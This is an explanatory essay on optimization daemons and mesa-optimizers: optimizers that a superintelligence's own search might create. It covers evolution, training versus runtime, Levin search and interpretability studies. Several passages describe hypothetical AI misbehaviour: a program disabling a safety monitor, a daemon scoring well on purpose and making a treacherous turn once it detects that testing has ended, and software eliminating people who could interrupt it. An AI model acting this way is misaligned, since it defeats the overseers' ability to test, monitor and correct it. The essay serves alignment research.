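# Optimization daemons arising at runtime from a superintelligence's own search and planning

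## What a daemon is and where the idea came from

An optimization daemon is an optimizer that another system's optimization has produced and whose goal differs from that system's. The term comes from AI safety research. A capable AI solves problems by searching through programs, hypotheses and plans, and some of the things it finds may themselves be able to search and plan. If the AI runs one of them, it is running a second optimizer, whose goal may differ from its own. This possibility is most puzzling for a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual field, that starts out with sound goals. Could its own thinking produce something that works against those goals?

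### Search, optimizers and goals

A search is any process that generates or compares candidates and keeps those that score well on some test. Route planning is a familiar example. Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of arguments about AI risk, reprinted in part in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 16*, describes Google Maps as comparing several routes, scoring each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displaying the best one. The displayed route has no effect until somebody drives it.

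Now suppose that a company needs a purchasing manager. It interviews twenty applicants, scores them and appoints one. This too is a search, but the person chosen then compares suppliers, negotiates and makes plans, using standards that the company only partly learned about in the interview. The company wants cheap and reliable supplies. The manager may want that too, or may mostly want an easy job and a good bonus, and for the first few years the two kinds of manager could look much the same from outside.

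*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition of an optimizer that most later writing relies on. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap, the paper's example, keeps water in the bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search. The cap is optimized, and the optimizer was the human designer who searched for a shape that would hold water.

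By this standard Google Maps is an optimizer, although the route it returns is not. The standard is fairly easy to meet, and most optimizers are harmless because their objectives cover something narrow, like routes. Google Maps can therefore be an optimizer and still, as Karnofsky argued, have no reason to trick anyone. Hubinger and colleagues are particularly concerned about objectives and search procedures that generalize to the real world. They also concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal, so the definition is a working assumption and may miss some dangerous systems.

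During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a model, such as a neural network, until the model scores well on some measure. Runtime is when the deployed system is thinking or acting. Training is a search over parameter settings, but a deployed system may also run searches of its own, such as for a proof, a drug, a shipping schedule or better software for its own use. A runtime daemon arises from a search that the deployed system conducts.

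### Evolution as the model case

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the concept around 2016 in an entry for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. *Optimization daemons* claims that a system under enough optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer, or even an intelligence, and calls the new optimizer a "daemon" of the process that applied the pressure. The entry adds that the word fits especially well when the new optimizer is powerful, or misaligned with that process. Strictly, then, Yudkowsky's definition would cover a daemon that has the same goal as the process that produced it. A narrower usage reserves the word for optimizers whose goals differ from that process's, because this difference is what makes them a safety problem.

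The entry's example is the human species. Natural selection optimized DNA for building organisms that replicate the DNA, and in one lineage this optimization was strong enough that the DNA came to specify a brain that could plan toward goals. At first, the goals people pursued correlated well with reproduction, which is how such brains spread. Then people began to create and share ideas. Their abilities grew very fast, their surroundings changed, and the correlation became unreliable. People who use contraception are still pursuing goals that came from evolution, but in circumstances where those goals no longer lead to more offspring.

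Yudkowsky also warns that although humans turned out more humane than the process that made them, this is no reason to expect the same of daemons produced by an AI's optimization. He bases this on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal.

People have often relied too heavily on this example. Hubinger and colleagues use it too, but they call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. *The evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 post, argues that evolution has no goals and shapes a heritable recipe from which a brain then develops, whereas AI training shapes the finished mind directly. It argues that no such recipe could make every adult, in every environment, care about something as abstract as genetic fitness, so evolution's failure to produce such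 adults is weak evidence about other processes. The post also disputes that humans are badly misaligned, given how many there are and how many want descendants. In an earlier debate on the same subject, *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, one respondent granted that calling fitness the "objective" of evolution is sloppy shorthand but still thought the analogy reasonable.

The 2026 critic does not refute the weak conclusion that a process that selects by some criterion can produce a thing with goals, and that those goals need not be to satisfy the criterion. The daemon argument needs only this from evolution, which shows that such an outcome is possible but not how often to expect it. If anything, the biological record suggests that it is rare, since most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that selection fixed in advance and do not plan. A superintelligence also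 differs from natural selection in an important way, because it can examine what it has found before using it, while natural selection could not examine a brain and work out what it would do next.

### The runtime case in the original idea

Yudkowsky's entry included the runtime case from the start, though most later discussion concerns goals that a model acquires in training. The entry describes AIs that deploy "powerful internal and external optimization pressures". Its one example from AI is an AI that heavily optimizes some internal system and is then "suddenly taken over by an erupting daemon". The daemon's goal was to maximize something that had previously correlated with the amount of available memory. The AI in this example has the same role as natural selection in the story about humans. The entry then lists four conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever anything applies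 optimization pressure.

### From a mailing list to "mesa-optimizer"

The comparison with evolution is older than the term "daemon". On 31 December 2003, the computer engineer Wei Dai sent a message titled "'friendly' humans?" to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, and later republished it as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai asked why people don't reliably act to spread their genes. In Dai's account, two things had kept human behavior in line with that goal: hardwired desires and the philosophies that children absorb. Birth control let people satisfy the desires without having children, and rapidly spreading ideas weakened the philosophies. Dai expected a superintelligence to find any constraints humans gave it just as easy to bypass.

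This is mostly an argument about an AI escaping its human makers, and the mechanism is contagion by ideas, so it differs from Yudkowsky's daemon in both respects. Dai touches on trouble inside the AI only near the end, saying that if a superintelligence consists of several internal agents, their channels of communication should be unfit for passing such ideas along. Dai later thought that the message had aged well apart from that last, hopeful paragraph. By Dai's account, hardly anyone noticed the message, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

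Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed the runtime case in reply to Karnofsky's proposal to build AI as a tool that only displays answers. In passages that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom argued that a versatile tool would need very powerful internal search and planning, and that these might produce agent-like behavior nobody had planned. For example, software looking for the best way to conduct its own search might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating the people who could interrupt it.

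Bostrom's scenario is a precursor of the daemon argument, but it describes a different problem. His alarming plan scores well because the software's criterion ignores what happens to people. An AI with sound goals would give the same plan a very low score and reject it. A daemon has a goal that the AI never had, so the daemon argument can apply even to an AI whose criterion is sound.

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts after the Arbital entry, which LessWrong's *Optimization daemons* dates to 11 and 23 February 2017. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* considers an agent that simulates another mind to get a rocket design from it. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* argues the claim in its title. Both posts are directly about a system and the products of its own reasoning.

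In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word that they gloss as "below", for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. They hoped it would supplant "optimization daemon", which had come out of discussions about humans and evolution and so carried anthropomorphic connotations. Their complaint is fair, because the old name suggests a spirit scheming against its host, while the definition doesn't require malice or self-awareness. The new term caught on, and the wiki of the forum LessWrong now lists "optimization daemons" as a former name for the concept.

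However, the two terms do not mean quite the same thing. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, not a subagent within it. They also generally treat the process that produces it as a simple algorithm rather than an intelligent agent, though they allow that some of their considerations carry over. A superintelligence that writes and launches a program is far from their central case, so the older term, "daemon", still suits it better.

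### The argument in six links

Put in order, the argument that a superintelligence with sound goals could fall victim to a runtime daemon runs as follows.

1. The space that the AI searches contains optimizers.
2. The search selects one of them.
3. The AI runs it.
4. Its goal differs from the AI's goal.
5. It gains influence over something that matters, such as the AI's later reasoning, its hardware or its actions.
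6. Nobody, the AI included, catches it in time.

The Arbital entry does not explain how its memory-hungry daemon would come about, but we can use the six links to construct one possible explanation. An AI wants a better program for dividing memory among its tasks. It tries many candidates, including some that plan ahead. One of these leaves the most memory free in every trial, so the AI installs it. The program's internal objective is free memory, which the AI valued only because it helped with its work. The program now decides which of the AI's computations get memory, and it can free a lot by denying memory to the ones that check on it. If no other check exists, all six links hold.

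All of these conditions have to hold, and ordinary searches fail one of the early ones. A commenter in the reading group on Bostrom's book was confident that no agent would emerge while a general-purpose constraint solver was running, and attributed this to the solver's transparency. The conclusion seems right, but there is a simpler reason for it. A constraint solver's candidates are lists of values for variables, and a list of values cannot search for anything, however opaque the process that found it. When the candidates are programs, some of them are optimizers, but a simple fixed rule may still beat them on the test. An AI might also study a program without running it, or use it only for answers that are easy to check, and either would leave a daemon with very little influence.

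A candidate can have a different goal from the search that selected it, even though it won by meeting the search's criterion. In the comments on his 2018 post *Open question*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways this can happen. An "upstream" daemon pursues something that led to good scores under the test conditions, as a taste for rich food once led to surviving children. A "downstream" daemon pursues some further goal and scores well on purpose, because only good performers stay in use. Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely, and much easier to deal with because testing over a wider range of situations should expose them. A downstream daemon has a motive to wait for the first chance to defect unnoticed. Dai noted in the same thread that the Arbital entry discusses only upstream daemons. Christiano answered that people usually describe daemons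 as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they grow more capable.

Because the links form a chain, their probabilities multiply. If $p_1$ to $p_6$ are the chances of each link holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that a single search ends badly is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6.$$

If all six factors are 0.9, the product is about 0.53, and if all are 0.5, it is 1 in 64. If one factor is 0.001, the product is at most 0.001, whatever the others are. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone who finds five of the links quite plausible can still reasonably dismiss the danger, and why that person has to be very sure that the sixth link fails.

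Assuming that the AI starts with sound goals removes the most common reasons for expecting it to do harm, which are that its makers gave it the wrong objective or that training instilled one. It also gives the AI a motive to stop a daemon at any step it can, since a daemon would damage what the AI is trying to protect. Evolution had no such motive. A company hiring a manager does, but it cannot read the manager's mind. The argument holds only if a system with both this motive and exceptional powers of inspection still selects, runs and fails to stop an optimizer that opposes it.

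## How daemons found at runtime differ from goals learned in training

Most published work on unwanted optimizers concerns goals that a model acquires in training, whereas the runtime argument assumes a system that has avoided this problem. Discussions of the two dangers use many of the same terms and some of the same reasoning, but several well-known arguments about training apply quite differently when a superintelligence is doing the searching.

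### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger and colleagues describe optimization at two levels. The base optimizer is the learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, which improves a model's score in many small steps. Programmers write the scoring rule, called the base objective. If the trained model is itself an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to rank its own possible outputs is its mesa-objective. Nobody writes this criterion, which is whatever happened to produce good scores during training. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a mesa-objective can arise this way whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, even one that only learns to predict the next word.

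Suppose developers train an agent to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that heads for red things earns the same score as one that heads for doors. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the door-seeker finds a door, while the red-seeker navigates just as skillfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the red-seeker pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general.

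They summarize the relationship in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, or rule of behavior, that a model with those parameters follows. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on $O_{\text{base}}$. The mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ does not appear in the first expression, so training affects it only through behavior. Similarly, a superintelligence that scored programs only by their outputs, with or without gradient descent, would affect any goals inside them only through those outputs.

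The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. Assuming that a superintelligence starts with sound goals means assuming that its developers have dealt with both problems, at least well enough that the trained system contains no bad goal.

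That last condition is easy to overlook, because a goal from training can stay hidden for a long time. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist, so it cleans very well. If it learns during deployment that the dirt still exists, it stops cleaning. Only its beliefs have changed, and its objective still dates from training. A sudden change of behavior late in a deployment is therefore weak evidence of a runtime daemon.

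A mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a subagent inside it, so a network with a bad mesa-objective has no sound part that could counteract it. When a search produces a daemon at runtime, the system that ran the search still has its original goals, at least at first.

### When a search favors optimizers

The 2019 paper includes a toy model of when training should produce a mesa-optimizer at all. Let $N$ be the number of situations that the model must handle, each needing a different policy. Let $P$ be the total optimization power that the base optimizer applies, measured in bits, where one bit cuts the set of possibilities in half. The model does $x$ bits of optimization for itself in each situation, and producing a model that can do this costs the base optimizer $f(x)$ bits. Whatever remains goes into tuning, spread over all $N$ situations. The best choice is then

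$$x^* = \arg\max_x \ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Each extra unit of internal search applies in full to every situation but reduces the tuning for each by $f'(x)/N$. More search is therefore worthwhile as long as $f'(x) < N$. When a model must handle millions of different situations, internal search is worth having even if it is very hard to find.

Many runtime searches have a much smaller $N$. An AI looking for a proof of one theorem needs something that works once, and with $N = 1$ an extra bit of built-in search helps only if it takes less than a bit of search to find. An AI looking for a scheduler that it will use in thousands of unforeseen situations is much closer to the training case. By this reasoning, searches for reusable tools deserve more suspicion than searches for single answers. The model is admittedly crude, and it leaves out an intelligent searcher's ability to write a planner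 from its knowledge of planning instead of stumbling on one, which makes $f(x)$ very small. But an AI that deliberately writes a planner also chooses the planner's objective, or at least tries to.

There is some dispute about whether training favors internal search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that people expect it to because they imagine a search for short programs, where a few lines of search code can replace a long list of answers. The post claims this reasoning is much weaker for modern deep learning, where every program gets a fixed amount of computation and programs are only weakly favored for being short. If so, the risk from training is lower than people often think. The argument is less reassuring about a deployed AI, which can look for short programs and run them for as long as they need.

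### The two cases compared

The comparison below describes the typical form of each case. "Retention" means continuing to use a candidate or its products after the search that found it has ended.

| | Goal learned in training | Runtime daemon |
|---|---|---|
| What does the searching | A simple learning algorithm, usually gradient descent | The deployed AI, which can reason about what it finds |
| What the search selects | Parameter settings for an entire model | A program, hypothesis or plan for some job |
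| How many trials select it | Usually a very large number of small updates | Anything from one trial to many millions, as the AI chooses |
| Whole system or part | The whole system | A part of the system, or a separate program that it runs |
| How long it lasts | As long as the model stays in use | Until the job ends, unless there is retention |
| Who can inspect it | Developers, both before and after release | The AI, and often nobody else |
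| What happens when somebody finds it | Developers retrain, alter or withdraw the model | The AI discards the candidate and searches again |

The main reason to think daemons would be easier to catch at runtime than in training is that the searcher is more intelligent. Hubinger and colleagues discuss selecting models partly by their inner workings. In the extreme form, the base optimizer would prove things about a model before accepting it. They considered this out of reach, mainly because people understood so little about the inside of neural networks. Developers' tools are still unreliable. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) tested an automated auditor, Obj-Disco, on a system trained with a reward that was meant to encourage helpfulness but can also encourage flattery. The auditor identified a misaligned objective in 58.8% of trials. The best alternative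 did so in 44.1% and needed a list of possible objectives that people had prepared beforehand. A superintelligence examining a scheduler it has just written should do far better. It can also write the scheduler in a form that is easy to examine, whereas gradient descent has no way to favor clear designs.

Candidates are also easier to discard than trained models. If developers discover a bad goal in a finished model, they may have to repeat months of training, so they will be under pressure to settle for a patch. An AI that distrusts one of its candidates can delete it and lose perhaps a few seconds of work. It can even reject candidates on suspicion alone, which would be impractical for developers to do with whole models.

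The chance that a runtime search finds a daemon may depend on how it generates candidates as well as how many it tries. Keeping the best of 1,000 random candidates applies about 10 bits of selection, and keeping the best of a million applies about 20. If only one random program in a billion were a capable optimizer, neither search would be likely to find one. Long training runs can build complicated machinery through many small improvements, which a brief, blind runtime search cannot do. But an AI that generates its candidates intelligently, or refines them over many rounds, can reach programs that random sampling would practically never produce.

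Two of the differences make runtime daemons more worrying. One is that testing has no fixed end. Developers can hold back a trained model until they have finished testing it. On the AXRP podcast, Evan Hubinger argued that this boundary between testing and deployment matters less than it seems to, because even a model that never stops training must respond to each new data point before anybody can correct the response. Each data point is in that sense a small deployment, and the real danger is an action too damaging to correct afterward. The same applies to each use of a runtime candidate. The AI has to decide for itself when it has tested a candidate enough, and it may do so thousands of times a day, mostly for candidates that don't seem important enough for a formal review.

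The other difference is that no developer is watching when a daemon arises at runtime. Even a perfect audit of the trained system before release leaves open whether a daemon will arise later. After release, a search may begin and end inside the AI's own computation faster than a person could read a report on it. Developers can inspect a trained model from outside, and their goals do not depend on how training went. At runtime the AI both runs the search and inspects the candidates, so if a candidate interferes with the inspection, there may be no independent check.

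The runtime case looks considerably milder when each search is considered on its own, because a sound and very capable system is inspecting something small that it can throw away. The comparison becomes less favorable when the AI keeps what it finds. A retained scheduler gradually takes on the features in the middle column of the table. It lasts, it handles many situations, and other parts of the system come to depend on it, which makes it hard to discard.

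### What counts as a new optimizer

So far, "optimizer" has meant something that searches by an objective it represents. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 paper and argued that this covers only half of what people mean by optimization. A selection process can try out options and compare them. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that generates and scores many candidates one after another, then returns a single result, which is the only one that matters. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, has to steer using its sensor readings and cannot go back to try a different path.

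Control comes in degrees. A bottle cap barely exercises any, because it senses nothing. A thermostat corrects deviations from a set temperature. A plant also corrects deviations, in much more complicated ways, but has no explicit goal stored inside it. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is but still calculate its course by formula. A chess program combines both kinds of optimization, because it plays each real game only once but chooses its moves by comparing many imagined continuations. Under the 2019 definition, the chess program is an optimizer but the plant is not.

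*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, by Demski, defines two terms for systems produced by training. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search, while a mesa-controller is anything that steers effectively toward some result, whether or not it searches. Demski thinks the two are equally concerning if they are equally effective, and that no clear line divides them. Methods range from brute-force search to a table of memorized answers, with heuristic search, methods like Newton's that use a problem's structure but still iterate, calculus-style methods that go straight to a solution, and decision trees in between. Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" seems to include every competent policy. Demski accepted this and proposed excluding systems that are totally myopic, meaning roughly that they answer the question in front of them without steering anything beyond it.

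In the earlier example, an AI installs a program to divide memory among its tasks. Suppose the program does no planning and simply suspends whichever task is using the most memory. If that task happens to be the AI's safety monitor, the program shuts it down, and Demski is right that the immediate harm is the same as if a scheming planner had done it. But once the AI moves the monitor to another machine, the fixed rule can no longer harm it, while a planner with the goal of freeing memory may look for a way to reach that machine. Demski similarly concedes that a system without an explicit goal has little reason to make several mistakes that all push in the same direction.

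It therefore seems sensible to keep the word "daemon" for products that search, as long as nobody takes this to mean that everything else is safe. This usage also fits the distinction between upstream and downstream daemons. An upstream daemon might be just an elaborate thermostat. Demski suggests that a downstream daemon, which performs well to serve some further goal, is more likely to plan explicitly, and so more likely to behave well only until a test is over (a "treacherous turn").

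It is also difficult to decide when an optimizer is new. A chess program that examines a million positions performs many small searches, but they all use the evaluation its makers gave it, so it has not acquired a second goal. A workable test is to ask where the optimizer's criterion came from. If a running system's own search produced the criterion, and something in the system ranks options by it, then a new optimizer has arisen at runtime. If the criterion was in place when training ended, the system is only using an old optimizer. If someone outside the system supplies the criterion, as when a user asks a language model for the cheapest supplier, the objective is new to the model, but the model's own search did not create it.

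### Learning inside a running model

The test is hardest to apply to models that learn while they run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines in-context learning as a model adapting to a task from the examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed. Only the hidden states (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it reads) change. The model is clearly learning something after training has ended, so this looks like an optimizer appearing at runtime.

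In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on a series of "bandit" problems. Each problem offered several options with unknown payouts, like a row of slot machines, and the payouts changed between problems. The researchers then froze the network's parameters. It still explored the options in each new problem and settled on the better ones, so it must have been learning through changes in its activations. Hubinger and colleagues regarded earlier work of this type as the closest machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

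This is less surprising than it sounds, because no fixed choice does well when the payouts keep changing. Any successful policy has to depend on past payouts, so good performance alone doesn't reveal whether the network is searching. The inner learner can differ from the algorithm that produced it. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) found that such networks pick up nearly all of a task's structure at once, while ordinary learners acquire it in stages. But training had rewarded high payouts all along. The preference for one machine over another arose at runtime, and it cannot search for anything.

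Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied the question in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023). They trained transformers to predict artificial sequences and found inside them a subsidiary learning algorithm that adjusted the model's predictions as new inputs came in. This algorithm amounted to gradient-based optimization of a definite objective. Zewe, in *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, reported related work at MIT, which found that large networks can contain smaller linear models in their hidden layers and train them to complete a new task. Although this sounds even more like a daemon, a linear model only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The large network does the training, using an algorithm it learned beforehand.

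The mathematics of a later result makes the division of labor plain. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) describes a proof that a suitably trained transformer, by writing out intermediate steps, can carry out several rounds of gradient descent on a linear regression problem. The input contains $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and the model has to estimate the weights that connect them. Starting from $w_0 = 0$, it computes

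$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \nabla L(w_k), \qquad L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Different examples lead to different weights, so the answer really is new at runtime. The loss $L$, which says what makes one answer better than another, has the same form for every input because training fixed it. An algorithm that training had installed is running, and its product is a list of numbers.

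Researchers do not agree that all in-context learning works this way. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes the main alternatives. One is that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model uses the examples to infer which previously learned task it is facing. Another attributes much of it to a few components that carry a compact representation of the task, known as a function vector. On these accounts there may be no inner optimizer. The paper also describes a proof that a single transformer can choose between different learning procedures according to the statistics of its input. This is the result closest to a runtime daemon, but the procedures still come from training.

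Clearer examples of learned search come from games. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues presented the first evidence from a network's internals that an agent can learn to plan without a built-in planner. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They located plans in the agent's hidden states and showed that altering these plans changed its moves.

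In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in a network of the same design. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, cuts back those that hit obstacles, and lets the strongest path suppress the alternatives. When the researchers removed the long-term information from the 59 channels that store paths, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

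Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, but they don't count von Oswald's transformers among them because regression is not agentic behavior. They also found a harmless mismatch of goals. The training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, but the values the network assigns to paths don't depend on length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because a short path joins up sooner when it grows from both ends, and by exploiting this they could make it take a longer one. This is good evidence for the 2019 framework, since the network searches and its criterion differs from the base objective. It isn't evidence of a runtime daemon, because training produced both the planner and its odd values, and only a route appears during play. They considered it unresolved whether modern AI agents optimize an internal goal in the same way.

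*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs that the chess network Leela Chess Zero looks ahead as far as the seventh future move. But in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers found the right move and its later layers replaced it, usually with something safer. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, and the researchers recovered the right move in 71.7% of them by counteracting the preference for safe play. An optimizer inside a larger system may therefore find the answer it was searching for and still not determine what the system does. For the argument about daemons, this means that running an optimizer may not be enough to give it power over something that matters.

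None of these experiments shows a goal arising at runtime, and their designs made that very unlikely. As they ran, the networks produced a preference for one slot machine, a set of regression weights, a route or a chess move, none of which can search. A deployed AI that writes and runs programs can produce ones that do search.

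## Searching over programs and running what is found

An AI that searches over programs usually evaluates each candidate by running it. A candidate may make plans of its own, so program search is the most direct way for a deployed AI to end up running an optimizer it did not set out to build.

### From writing a candidate to keeping it

Suppose an AI is searching for a better program for scheduling deliveries. It generates a candidate, runs it on a few hundred days of past orders, scores the resulting schedules by total delay, and keeps the program if it beats the best one so far. Then it generates new candidates, often by varying the ones it kept, and tests them the same way.

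A candidate program does nothing until the AI runs it. If it happens to be an optimizer, running it makes a second optimizer active before the AI has chosen it for anything. The search rejects most candidates, so it may run many optimizers for each one it selects.

A running candidate program can affect more or less depending on how well the AI isolates it. If it can reach a network or the files that hold the scores, it can interfere immediately. In a sealed environment, it can only use up time and memory until the AI reads its output, so its first outside effect is through its score. If the AI records only one of 1,000 possible scores, the candidate can pass on at most about 10 bits, but those bits still influence the rest of the search by helping decide which code the AI varies next.

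A candidate program can affect later events only if the AI keeps its output or some of its code. The AI might keep tomorrow's delivery schedule and delete the program that made it, and then the program's influence ends with that schedule. If the AI installs the program instead, it will handle orders that weren't in its tests, possibly for years. Pieces of its code can also be reused in later candidates.

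*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes installing such a program as passing the buck, because the AI has found only something that can search for a solution. This gives misalignment two chances to occur instead of one, since the test may miss part of the AI's goal and the program's objective may differ from the test. Demski and Garrabrant think the objective is likely to differ somewhat, because repeating the original search would gain nothing. The new program therefore has to simplify the problem, probably by aiming at something easier that usually goes along with a good score.

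### Levin search and a worked example

Levin search, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, is an idealized method for which we can calculate which programs a search will reach first. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces it with a choice between two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both side by side at half speed and stop when either one finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search does the same with all programs. There are infinitely many of them, so they cannot have equal shares of the computer's time, and a program of $l$ bits gets the share $2^{-l}$. Each extra bit halves the share. A program that needs $t$ steps therefore finishes when the search as a whole has taken about

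$$2^{l} \times t$$

steps. Many programs never stop, or print something irrelevant, so the search has to check every output, and $t$ includes the time for that check. In logarithms, programs compete on $l + \log_2 t$. One more bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time.

Suppose two programs can solve the same problem. A direct solver, 40 bits long, contains a method specific to the problem and takes $2^{10}$ steps. An optimizer, 30 bits long, contains no such method and finds the answer by searching, which takes $2^{25}$ steps.

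| Program | Length | Steps needed | Levin search reaches it after | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solver | 40 bits | $2^{10}$ | $2^{50}$ steps | 13 days |
| Optimizer | 30 bits | $2^{25}$ | $2^{55}$ steps | 14 months |
| Direct solver for a harder problem | 60 bits | $2^{10}$ | $2^{70}$ steps | 37,000 years |

Levin search finds the direct solver 32 times sooner than the optimizer. A search that ranks programs by length alone picks the optimizer, because it ignores how long the optimizer takes to run. (The Solomonoff prior, a way of weighting hypotheses in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight, also ignores running time.)

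On the harder problem, the direct solver needs 60 bits of problem-specific method. If the optimizer still takes $2^{55}$ steps of search, it now comes first even in Levin search. It would still come first with a much longer running time, as long as that stayed below $2^{40}$ steps. Optimizers therefore have the advantage when a problem's specific solution takes a long program and general-purpose planning takes a comparatively short one. People would probably most want a superintelligence for problems of this kind.

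The lengths in this example are unrealistic if we take them literally, since 30 bits is less than four characters of text. We can better read them as probabilities. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, gives a version of Levin search that sets a time limit $T$, tries every program $q$ for up to $P(q) \times T$ steps, and doubles $T$ if nothing works. This version uses $P(q)$, the probability that the searcher gives to $q$ in advance, in place of length. Thirty bits can then mean that the AI has about a one-in-a-billion chance of proposing the program. A planning algorithm that the AI already knows therefore takes little searching to find, however long its code is.

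The example also shows that a program can run even if the search never returns it. By the time Levin search finds the direct solver after $2^{50}$ steps, it has run the 30-bit optimizer for $2^{20}$ of those steps, or about a million, spread throughout the search. That is far too few for the optimizer to finish.

Some searches inevitably run other searches. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, discusses a procedure called SIMPLE, which lists all programs and runs the first on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on. SEARCH, a more refined version of Levin search, is itself a program, so it appears in SIMPLE's list and SIMPLE eventually runs it. Hutter uses this to prove that SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor. The inner search is an optimizer but not a daemon, because it looks for a solution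 to the same problem as the outer one. Still, the example shows that a space of arbitrary programs contains optimizers.

Standard Levin search is meant for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a number, and it returns an answer only after checking it, which is a useful safeguard. If only one answer is correct, the goals of the program that found it make no difference to the output. If many answers are correct, an optimizer could choose among them for its own purposes, but the AI still knows that the one it receives is correct.

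The safeguard goes away once an AI keeps the program and relies on answers it does not check. In practice, an AI has a strong incentive to keep the code it finds. Hutter's 2007 guide explains that enormous constant factors make the original method unusable, and that Schmidhuber's practical variants save time partly by reusing subroutines from earlier, simpler problems.

### Why passing tests does not settle the matter

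An AI will test a program before keeping it. This works reasonably well for most software, because bugs don't depend on whether anyone is watching. Testing is less reliable for daemons because they may make a treacherous turn, Bostrom's 2014 term for good behavior that lasts only while an AI is weak or under observation. Demski and Garrabrant apply the idea to the products of a search, where a candidate that becomes aware of the search may look for signs that testing is over.

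This requires a fairly sophisticated candidate. It must have some information about the process selecting it, be able to distinguish a test from real use, and have a goal that being kept would serve. A program that contains a detailed model of its surroundings and plans far ahead might meet these conditions, but a short scheduling script could meet none of them.

Suppose a program fails with probability $\varepsilon$ each time it runs, both in tests and in real use. Its chance of passing $n$ tests in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of passing 1,000 tests is only about 5%, so 1,000 passes are good evidence that the true rate is lower. But this calculation assumes that the program is as likely to fail in tests as in real use. A program that fails only in real use would pass every test, so running more tests would not help the AI detect it.

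One response is to stage fake deployments, so that a candidate program cannot detect when testing has ended. Demski and Garrabrant consider nesting several of these. They expect this to work poorly, because machine learning usually optimizes for good average performance, whereas a treacherous program can wait to make its one error until the moment when that error does the most damage. The tester also cannot tell the program which moments matter most, because the plan depends on the program being unable to identify them.

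A superintelligence could stage much more convincing tests than human developers can. If a candidate can never rule out that it is in a test, it might behave well indefinitely, which would be nearly as good as having the right goal. But some situations are hard to fake. If an input contains the result of a calculation far too large for anyone to have done for a test, a capable candidate could infer that the situation is real.

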